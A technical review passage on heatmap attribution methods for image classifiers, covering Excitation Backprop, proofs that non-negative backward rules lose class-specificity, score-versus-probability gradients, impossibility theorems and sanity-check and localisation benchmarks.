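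One remedy is to show several regions. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects as many sufficient sets as it can find for each image, using irregular patches that follow the image's contours instead of a grid. Shitole and colleagues arrange up to three sufficient regions in a "structured attention graph", which they also tested with users. Below each region, the graph shows what remains as patches are removed one at a time, with the network's confidence at each stage. For a photograph of a seashore that VGG misclassified as "shopping cart", the graph showed a confidence of more than 83% for a fence and its reflection together and 52% for the fence alone, while the reflection alone was not enough. A heatmap could have highlighted both the fence and the reflection without showing how they combine.

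## What mathematics shows about class-specificity

A heatmap that leaves out alternative regions can still be right about the region it marks, but one that hardly depends on the chosen class has a more basic fault. Zhang and colleagues noticed this fault when their plain map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra, and they introduced the contrastive map in response. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced it to the propagation rule, which tends to erase the difference between classes as the signal passes down through many layers.

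### Products of non-negative matrices

Each step of Excitation Backprop multiplies the arriving signal by a matrix. The matrix has one column for each upper unit, and the column lists the shares of that unit's signal that go to its children in the layer below. Passing through $n$ layers multiplies the signal by the product $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n$, where $Z_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the image. The MWP map for a class is one column of this product.

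Excitation Backprop uses the $z^+$ rule, as do Deep Taylor decomposition and one form of LRP. The rule counts only positive contributions, so no share is negative. That form of LRP starts from the class score instead of 1, which only multiplies the whole map by a constant.

A small example shows what happens to such products. Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix,

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

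The signal for one class starts on the first unit and the signal for another class on the second.

| Layers passed | Map for the first class | Map for the second class | Gap in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3, and both maps approach $(\frac47,\frac37)$. In the limit, all columns of the product point in the same direction. Such a matrix has rank one and has the form $c\gamma^{\top}$, with a fixed column $c$ and a fixed row $\gamma^{\top}$. If a signal $v$ enters at the top, the result is

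$$c\gamma^{\top}v=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c,$$

which is the column $c$ multiplied by a single number. The choice of class can change only this number, and software removes even that difference when it rescales the map for display.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product $A_1A_2A_3\cdots$ of a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix under certain conditions. The matrices' sizes must allow multiplication and stay below some bound, and no matrix may have a column of zeros. The sequence must also approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

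The proof uses the largest angle between any two columns of the product. When we multiply by another matrix, each new column is a mixture of the old ones with non-negative weights, so it lies between them. The largest angle therefore can't grow, and Sixt and colleagues show that it shrinks to zero under their conditions.

The condition about right angles matters because two non-negative columns are at right angles exactly when the two units share no children. At the top of the toy network, the two classes share no children, since class A sends its whole signal to $h_1$ and class B sends its to $h_2$, so this step doesn't bring the two signals any closer. The next step brings them closer because both hidden units take input from $x_2$. The cosine of the angle between the two maps (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction) rises from 0 to 0.2.

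Convolutional layers with filters one pixel wide don't mix positions, so convergence happens separately at each position, among the channels. This does little harm to Excitation Backprop's heatmaps, because they add up the channels and the total at each position stays the same. Wider filters mix neighbouring positions, though convergence across the image is slower than in fully connected layers. In ResNet50 the last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few successive filters of width three connect most of the grid.

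The theorem applies to infinitely long products, so we can't use it to work out how much of the class signal survives in a network with 16 or 50 layers. To estimate how quickly the columns converge, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG16's layers, treating every filter as one pixel wide. The columns became identical, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. Trained weights are not random, but measurements on trained networks, described in the next section, show the same tendency.

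The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary gradients, because their matrices contain negative weights as well as positive ones. It also doesn't apply to methods that only change the image and observe the output. I-GOS combines gradients with changes to the image, so it doesn't have this particular fault.

### How far the remedies go

Zhang and colleagues stop the signal at a middle layer instead of sending it all the way down, which leaves out many of the matrices. In the example, stopping after one layer preserves a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.027. But the remaining layers are at the top, and in VGG16 they include three fully connected layers, where signals mix most thoroughly. GoogleNet has only one such layer, so early stopping should help it more.

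Contrastive subtraction is a stronger remedy. In the example, a difference signal of $(1,-1)$ becomes $(0.3,-0.3)$ after one layer and $(0.027,-0.027)$ after three. The signal shrinks but keeps its direction, so rescaling fully restores the contrast. Zhang and colleagues subtract at the top and propagate the difference down, which also avoids subtracting two nearly equal maps at the end, when rounding errors can be larger than the remaining difference.

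Sixt and colleagues accept that subtraction makes the maps more class-specific, but they argue that the underlying convergence remains. The two-unit example hides this, because with two units a difference signal that sums to zero has only one possible direction, apart from its sign. Three units allow more:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.3&0.05\\0.3&0.4&0.3\\0.05&0.3&0.65\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two contrasts that start as $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)$ become $(0.1085,-0.001,-0.1075)$ and $(0.1075,0.001,-0.1085)$ after three layers. Both now highlight the first unit, although the second contrast started at zero there. Subtraction removes the direction that all maps share, but the remainders can then converge on a second shared direction. This fits Sixt and colleagues' prediction that contrastive maps would lose their class-specificity again in a network with more fully connected layers.

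Contrastive LRP also subtracts a second map, but it makes that map from all the other classes together, whereas c-MWP reverses the chosen class's own weights. It scales the chosen class's map and the second map to a total of one each, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. In the toy network, where B is the only other class, both methods give $(\frac23,0,0)$. Sixt and colleagues find that contrastive LRP doesn't remove the convergence either.

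In the fully connected layers, users of LRP often apply a rule that keeps the sign of every contribution, and in the convolutional layers they apply the $\alpha\beta$ rule. In a network built from ReLUs, max pooling and layers without biases, the first rule is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input, so the class signal reaches the convolutional layers intact and only begins to converge there. In VGG16, the class can then change how strongly a region stands out, but not which details stand out within it. ResNet50 gains less from combining the rules, because its final averaging step gives every position the same gradient and the overlapping filters below it mix the positions.

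Convergence can still occur when the matrices contain some negative values. LRP converges at the common setting of $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, it converges less on VGG16, but the maps are noisier. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference image, was the only modified backward rule that passed Sixt and colleagues' tests. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged. Excitation Backprop's contrast introduces negative values only at the top layer, and below that the positive and negative signals pass through the same non-negative matrices.

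Sixt and colleagues also suggest that so few people noticed the problem because most photographs in ImageNet show objects of a single class, so a map that covers the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. They add that class-specificity may matter less in some uses. For example, low-level local features may be enough to explain an Alzheimer's diagnosis from a brain scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

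### Guided backpropagation and partial image recovery

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives an earlier proof, often cited in the same debate, about deconvolution and guided backpropagation. In the backward pass, guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU, as deconvolution does. It also blocks the signal wherever the ReLU was inactive in the forward pass, as the ordinary gradient does.

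Nie and colleagues first consider a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, all with random weights. They prove that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is chosen. Each filter responds to a patch of the image only if its weights point roughly towards that patch. Averaging the weights of all the filters that respond cancels out the parts that point in other directions and leaves a result proportional to the patch. Putting the patches together gives back the image. For colour filters three pixels wide, on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1.

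In the same network, the plain gradient and deconvolution give random noise. Adding max pooling makes deconvolution behave much like guided backpropagation, because pooling usually selects units that were active. Deconvolution never recovers the image perfectly, which may explain the texture-like patterns in its maps.

The argument for trained networks is less rigorous. Trained filters respond only to certain patches, such as those with edges, so the method recovers only part of the image. To explain why the result hardly depends on the class, Nie and colleagues compare the weights leading to two units in VGG16's first fully connected layer. They find very similar distributions and infer that the two units send nearly the same signal down to the image. But similar distributions don't guarantee this, since two units can have the same collection of weights attached to different inputs. Their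 experiments are stronger evidence for the conclusion than this comparison.

Qi and colleagues cite a paper by Nie and colleagues for the claim that Excitation Backprop sometimes highlights irrelevant parts of the image. That paper doesn't support the claim, because it doesn't discuss Excitation Backprop and its proof does not apply to the method. The proof depends on adding up the filters' signed weights, whereas Excitation Backprop drops the negative weights, multiplies by activations and rescales at every unit. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues does apply, but it shows a different fault, insensitivity to the class. A map that ignores the class may still highlight regions that matter to the network.

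### Class scores and probabilities

Even a method that responds strongly to the class can mislead if it explains the wrong output. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. If we add the same function $g(x)$ to every score, the probabilities stay the same for every image, but each score's gradient changes by the gradient of $g$. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that the gradient of a single class score can have any structure without changing how the network classifies images.

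In the toy network, let $g(x)=10x_3$. The scores at $x=(2,1,1)$ rise from 3 and 1 to 13 and 11, and the probability of A is still 0.88. The gradient of A's score changes from $(3,2,-5)$ to $(3,2,5)$, so $x_3$ changes from the strongest evidence against A to the strongest evidence for it. Mask search has the same problem if it looks for a mask that lowers the class score, as I-GOS does. Removing $x_3$ raised A's score from 3 to 8 before $g$ was added, but now lowers it from 13 to 8. With or without $g$, removing $x_3$ raises the probability of A from 0.88 to almost 1.

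Excitation Backprop is vulnerable too. Adding $2h_2$ to both scores changes A's weights on the hidden units from 3 and −1 to 3 and 1, which changes the MWP map for A from $(\frac23,\frac13,0)$ to $(\frac49,\frac13,\frac29)$. "Not A" now has no excitatory child, so there is nothing to subtract, and the contrastive map is the same as the MWP map.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering VGG19 so that all class scores depend strongly on the units in one corner of the final pooling layer. This changes heatmaps based on the scores but leaves the probabilities exactly the same.

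Ordinary training is unlikely to add such a function by design, but the usual training objective doesn't rule it out, because it depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why score gradients usually look sensible. They point out that a class score can also be read, up to a constant, as a measure of how typical an image is of that class. They hypothesize that training happens to make this implicit model of typical images resemble the real data. In experiments on small photographs, training that improved the resemblance made the gradients clearer and more useful as explanations, and training that reduced it did the opposite. A score gradient may thus show what would make a picture more typical of cats, which need not be what leads the network to choose "cat" over "dog".

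The gradient of the probability does not have this ambiguity:

$$\nabla P_c=P_c\Big(\nabla S_c-\sum_kP_k\nabla S_k\Big).$$

Any function we add to all the scores cancels inside the brackets. For the toy network the formula gives $0.105\cdot(4,2,-8)$, or about $(0.42,0.21,-0.84)$, with or without the added function. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests which remove pixels should also measure probabilities or accuracy. Qi and colleagues do so in their deletion and insertion scores, although their search uses the class score. Using probabilities does not fully solve the problem, however. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two networks can have nearly the same loss, the quantity that training minimises, but very different loss gradients.

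### Explaining one class against the others

The formula for the probability gradient already contains a contrast between classes. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, made this explicit in 2022. Their weighted contrast takes the map $\phi^c$ for the chosen class and subtracts the maps for all the others,

$$\phi^c-\sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s\phi^s,\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k\neq c}e^{S_k}},$$

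so that the strongest rivals count most. Since $P_s=(1-P_c)\alpha_s$, the gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla P_c=P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\nabla S_c-\sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s\nabla S_s\Big).$$

The weighted contrast of gradients is therefore the gradient of the probability, up to scale. Likewise, for any method whose map is a linear function of the gradient, including Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, starting the backward pass from the probability instead of the score gives the weighted contrast of the maps, up to scale.

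*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, by Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, repeated that paper's main experiments in 2025. One experiment, run on nine networks, changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction given by each kind of map. Following the plain score gradient mainly raised the class score, while following the weighted contrast, or a simpler contrast with only the strongest rival, raised the probability and the accuracy.

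They also trained VGG16 to distinguish 200 species of birds and selected photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for one of the top two species, blurred the rest, and measured that species' probability relative to the other's.

| Species explained | Whole photograph | Regions from the score map | Regions from the contrastive map |
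|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The contrastive map can thus find regions that favour the second species strongly enough to reverse the network's preference. But it has this advantage only when there is a close rival. In photographs where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the figures for the most likely species were 0.981 with the score map and 0.979 with the contrastive map. Eriksson and colleagues think the many weak rivals largely cancel each other out in the weighted sum.

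They regard the main result as unsurprising, because a map derived from the probability should do well when the test measures probability. They also found an error in the published formula for changing the pixels and learned from Wang and Wang that the actual change had been three times the published size. Their numerical results matched the original ones, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. On a vision transformer, most of the Grad-CAM maps made no sense with or without the contrast. A method that traces attention back to the image patches worked better and could separate the rice from the noodles in a photograph.

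Whether it is better to explain probabilities or scores depends on the method. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods of the Grad-CAM type did better with probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with scores, and results for plain gradient methods varied. Anyone who publishes a heatmap therefore needs to state which output it explains.

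### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader negative result. For a large class of methods, a heatmap need not help a user do better than guessing when predicting how the output would change if one input moved slightly up or down.

The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input over the possible sets of other inputs.

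Even for a function of one input, a user cannot tell from a credit that satisfies completeness whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. The function $f(x)=x$ is rising at 1. A second function rises from 0 to 1.2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at $x=1$. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so completeness requires a credit of 1 for both.

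The general theorem treats the user's question as a test between two hypotheses about the network. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all networks for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any rule that uses only the credits of a complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

and a coin toss already reaches 1. The theorem requires that the baseline lie outside the range of small changes in question, and that the family of possible networks be rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions with either behaviour. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second requirement.

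This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients fail on a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested small networks on three image collections. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. So did the plain gradient and two other local methods, even though the plain gradient provably works for sufficiently small changes. The test concerned changes to one pixel at a time, a much narrower question than which region of a photograph matters.

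*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally good models can rely on different features, so the theorem bears more on comparisons between models than on a heatmap for one fixed network.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, so it does not apply to Excitation Backprop. The method's MWP map adds up to one regardless of the score, so it is not complete. Multiplying the map by the score, as LRP in effect does, can correct the total but does not make the method linear. For the score $3x_1-x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a complete and linear method with a baseline of zero must give credits of 3 and −1, while the $z^+$ rule gives 2 and 0.

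Mask search is not covered either, because the values of the finished mask are neither complete nor linear, even though I-GOS uses averaged gradients to choose its search direction. Bilodeau and colleagues list I-GOS, iGOS++, RISE and Fong and Vedaldi's masks among the methods that do better in practice on many tasks, but say that nobody has yet established mathematically when such methods are reliable. For changes that are not vanishingly small, they prove a guarantee for one simple procedure, evaluating the network many times on changed inputs. They estimate that testing whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output of a sufficiently smooth network takes about 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

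## Tests that scramble the network or change the class

Two simple experiments can show how class-specific a trained network's heatmaps are, which a theorem about infinitely long products can't. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, which destroys its ability to classify. The other keeps the network unchanged and computes the heatmap for a different class. A heatmap that explains the network's decision should change in both cases.

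Looking at heatmaps can't replace these tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a classifier. They proposed randomisation tests as a minimum requirement.

### Scrambling the weights

Suppose that scrambling the top layer of the toy network changes A's weights on the two hidden units from 3 and −1 to 1 and 2. The gradient for A changes from $(3,2,-5)$ to $(1,3,3)$, and the MWP map changes from $(\frac23,\frac13,0)$ to $(\frac16,\frac13,\frac12)$. The MWP map changes less freely because each hidden unit passes a third of its signal to $x_2$, so $x_2$ keeps exactly a third of the credit under any new weights that leave A with an excitatory child.

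Adebayo and colleagues scrambled Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages from the top layer to the bottom, and made a new heatmap at each stage. They also scrambled single layers while keeping the others intact, with similar results. To compare heatmaps, they used rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, a comparison of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which later studies adopted. For two maps $a$ and $b$, SSIM compares small patches at the same position:

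$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\,m_a m_b+k_1}{m_a^2+m_b^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2\,c_{ab}+k_2}{v_a+v_b+k_2}.$$

Here $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ is its variance and $c_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two patches. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small. Identical patches score 1. If the patches have the same mean, a variance of 0.04 each and zero covariance, the score is about 0.01 when $k_2$ is 0.0009.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the scrambling progressed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Results for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in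 the map even when the gradients are random.

A second test kept the training procedure but shuffled the labels of the training images. The network had to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. On handwritten digits, the gradient map differed substantially from that of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence.

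Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's maps did not change however much of the network they scrambled. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical when the scrambling reached the early layers. Without the bug, the map still stays the same when only the last layer is random, so the method ignores the final step of the decision but does depend on early layers. The original paper also shows virtually indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps of a child's hand X-ray from a trained network and a fully random copy, but the same bug may have contributed to that similarity.

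### Changing the class

Adebayo and colleagues did not test Excitation Backprop, but Sixt and colleagues tested the $z^+$ rule, which Excitation Backprop shares with one form of LRP. They used 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG16 and ResNet50. They first compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two heatmaps was very close to 1 for the $z^+$ rule and most other modified backward rules. It was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. On one photograph, VGG16's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

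The weight test divided the methods into the same two groups. With the $z^+$ rule, the heatmap stayed nearly the same even after the scrambling reached the convolutional layers. Scrambling the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, because LRP starts from the class score and random weights can make that score negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher similarity. Excitation Backprop starts from 1, so it would not have this problem.

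Their third measure tracks the loss of the class signal from layer to layer. They replaced the signal at a chosen layer with two lists of random numbers, passed both down through the network by the method's own rule, and computed the cosine between the results at each layer. A cosine of 1 or −1 means the two signals differ only in scale or sign. In the two-unit example of the previous section, the cosine between the two class maps rises from 0.84 after one layer to 0.999 after three.

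In the trained networks, the cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, though not for DeepLIFT. The $z^+$ rule was among the fastest to converge. Even in a six-layer network trained on small photographs, the rule's median cosine was above 0.999999.

### How far the results apply to Excitation Backprop

Sixt and colleagues ran the $z^+$ rule down to the pixels. Apart from the overall scale and the treatment of biases, this is the plain MWP map continued to the input. Zhang and colleagues instead stopped at a middle layer and summed the channels at each position.

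The cosine measure can't show whether those earlier maps are also insensitive to the class, because in convolutional layers it compares the mix of channels at each position separately. Two signals can have the same mix everywhere while one is strongest on the left of the image and the other on the right. Their cosine would then be 1 everywhere, but their MWP maps would differ. The random-class test does compare whole maps, but only at the pixels, after the signal has passed through all the layers that Zhang and colleagues leave out. This test is therefore strong evidence against running the plain rule to the input, but weaker evidence against the heatmaps they recommend.

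Sixt and colleagues predicted that the contrastive map would stop being class-specific in networks with more fully connected layers, but they did not test this and report no measurements for the map.

### Whether the task decides the result

A correct heatmap can also stay the same when the network is scrambled. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained and a random network may both respond to it, and a correct heatmap would highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original test therefore mixes up the effect of the method with that of the task. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show one object in the centre.

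They designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included "espresso". A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Its guided backpropagation map covered only the espresso, whereas a random network's map covered both photographs. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so these tasks gave no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

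These experiments show that guided backpropagation depends on what a network has learned. They don't show that it depends on the last layers, because the compared networks can differ in every layer. Yona and Greenfeld also didn't compare maps for two classes from the same network. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues, who found that the early layers shape the map and the choice of class hardly matters.

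### Why scrambled networks keep image structure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting test results. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did badly when the team scrambled the network, but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when the team blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments don't depend on that.

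They give three reasons why scrambling from the top should leave part of a faithful map unchanged:

- If the intact lower layers do not respond to a region, no layer above can use it. With only the upper layers of VGG16 scrambled, LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake blank.
- Skip connections carry signals around the scrambled weights. After the team scrambled one late convolutional layer of ResNet34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so the heatmap had little reason to change.
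- Strongly active units tend to dominate whatever random weights follow. Suppose a unit draws on two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group matches or exceeds it with a probability of only about 3%.

The third reason applies directly to Excitation Backprop, which multiplies by the activations at every step.

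The team also objects to SSIM because its formula gives two unrelated patches a score near zero, so a method that returned random noise would pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether scrambling affects a heatmap at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

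Their explanation works less well for the random-class test, which leaves the network unchanged. Regions that the lower layers ignore should stay blank for every class, and noise may exaggerate how much the gradient maps differ. But neither point explains why a faithful method should give almost the same map for a cat and a spaniel when the network gives them different scores.

### Repairing the tests

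Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried several fixes to the scrambling test on ten methods, including the $z^+$ rule. The simplest is to scramble from the bottom up, which disrupts the activations that all later layers depend on. On ImageNet, scrambling a single layer from either end reduced accuracy to chance. Every method's heatmap changed more with the bottom-up order, including those of the $z^+$ rule and guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected before. But the ranking of the methods changed only slightly. This order also can't show whether a map ignores the later layers, since it scrambles the early ones first.

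To reduce the advantage of methods with noisy heatmaps, Hedström and colleagues averaged each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Gradient maps then looked less sensitive to the weights, while $z^+$ maps hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap.

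Another repair drops the comparison of pixels altogether. It sorts a heatmap's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the values spread evenly over the bins. The test score is the relative rise in entropy after scrambling the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{scrambled})-\xi(\text{original})}{\xi(\text{original})}.$$

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. The score avoids SSIM and needs only two heatmaps, but it ignores where the values lie, so a map whose bright patch moved to the opposite corner would score zero.

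Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on this test, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every network and dataset. Scrambling the network changed the heatmaps from all ten methods to some extent, so all ten passed in the limited sense that Binder and colleagues recommend.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests from 0 to 1 by whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the repaired ones scored between 0.53 and 0.74. The repairs usually raised the score, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

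Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of vision transformer, scrambling from the deepest layers and measuring correlations between absolute values. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity doesn't establish this, because random noise would also produce it.

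### The missing test for I-GOS

None of these studies tested I-GOS or iGOS++. Adebayo and colleagues came closest by including plots for Fong and Vedaldi's mask search in their appendix, but they don't discuss the results. SEAMS provides the most relevant evidence. Its masks for a trained network and a randomized copy were far less alike than its masks from repeated searches on one trained network. But SEAMS has a different objective from I-GOS and fills the masked-out areas differently.

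Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, object that mask searches rely on constraints such as smoothness, which can shape a heatmap independently of the network. The coarse grid and total variation penalty in I-GOS are constraints of this kind, so a scrambling test of I-GOS would be useful. *CAMERAS* presents its own gradient-based method as free of such influences and shows that the method's maps change as soon as the scrambling starts.

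The standard tests would not work well for I-GOS. With 1,000 classes, the average class probability is 0.001, and Qi and colleagues found that I-GOS works poorly below 0.01. A search on a scrambled network, or for a random class, would often fail and return an arbitrary mask. I-GOS would then pass the test because this mask would differ from the original. A fairer test would compare the masks for two classes that both appear in the same photograph and both have a substantial probability. It would also need repeated runs for each class, because random noise in the search can change the mask for the same class.

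## Tests of whether the heatmap lands on the object

If a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, the heatmap for "elephant" should peak on the elephant and the heatmap for "zebra" on the zebra. Several large photo collections include boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects, so researchers can check this automatically on thousands of images. These localisation tests were the main evidence for Excitation Backprop in 2016 and are still common. They compare the heatmap with where a person marked the object, but the classifier may have relied on other parts of the image.

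### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game for crowded scenes. For each class labelled in an image, they made a heatmap and took its highest point. The point counts as a hit if it lies on any object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The margin makes the comparison fairer to CAM, whose maps have only 7 positions along the shorter side of the image. The score is the average of the accuracies for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A method that hits in 90 of 100 images for "person" and in 1 of 10 for "remote control" scores 50%, the average of 90% and 10%, although it hit in 91 of 110 cases.

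The test images were 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes. All three networks had been trained on ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues retrained only the last layer for the new classes. In the game, the class comes from the image's labels, even if the network would not have predicted it.

Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, so always pointing at the centre of the image already scores 69.5% on VOC. The plain gradient on GoogleNet scores 79.3%, only ten points more. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for difficult images of the kind described earlier, with small objects and at least one other class present. The results for the difficult COCO images, in per cent, were:

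| Method | CNN-S | VGG16 | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Plain gradient | 30.1 | 30.7 | 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 28.4 | 30.8 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 24.0 | – | 32.7 |
| CAM | – | – | 35.0 |
| MWP map | 27.7 | 32.5 | 37.1 |
| c-MWP map | 37.0 | 44.2 | 48.3 |

The table has gaps because the LRP software took 30 seconds per map on VGG16 and because CAM works only on networks without fully connected layers, such as GoogleNet.

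The contrastive map scored highest on all three networks. With GoogleNet it was the best method for 69 of the 80 classes, and it did especially well on small objects such as ties and remote controls. The plain MWP map was hardly better than the gradient, and on CNN-S it was worse, so Excitation Backprop's advantage on this test comes from the contrast. The advantage also depends on the images. On the full VOC set with CNN-S, the contrastive map scored 78.7% and the gradient 78.6%.

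The difficult images also provide indirect evidence of class-specificity. A heatmap that ignores the class has the same highest point for every class, so it can hit either the elephant or the zebra but not both, unless they overlap. The c-MWP map scores high, so its peak probably moves with the class, although Sixt and colleagues did not measure whether it does. The scores are not evidence about the rest of the map, because only the highest point counts.

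### Boxes and phrases

The ranking of the two maps reverses when the task is to draw a box around an object. Zhang and colleagues used about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each labeled with its dominant object. They kept every pixel whose heatmap value exceeded a multiple of the map's average and drew the tightest box around those pixels. To compare this box with one a person had drawn, they computed the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU below 0.5 counts as an error.

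With GoogleNet, the error rate was 38.7% for the MWP map and 57.0% for the c-MWP map. It was 41.6% for both the gradient and deconvolution, 48.1% for CAM and 57.8% for LRP.

The results reverse because the two maps cover different areas. Suppose a dog fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the contrastive map marks only its head, in a box of 40 by 50. A point on the head counts as a hit in the pointing game, but the IoU of the two boxes is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2, which counts as an error. The plain map also marks the body, which has features that many animals share. It would mark other animals too in a crowded scene, but most ImageNet photographs don't contain any.

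The thresholds support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold multiple separately for each method, and the best value for the c-MWP map was zero, which keeps every positive pixel. A higher threshold can only shrink the box, so the c-MWP boxes must have been too small more often than too large.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. It modifies Grad-CAM so that the weight of a feature map can vary from place to place, and merges maps from a coarse and a finer layer. On 1,401 VOC photographs, it had the best pointing-game score, 94.7%, but an IoU of only 26.1%. Grad-CAM++, an older variant of Grad-CAM, scored 88.2% on the pointing game and had an IoU of 42.8%. The objects covered 44% of the image on average, so a diffuse map overlapped with them better than a concentrated one. For objects smaller than a tenth of the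 image, the concentrated maps had the highest IoU.

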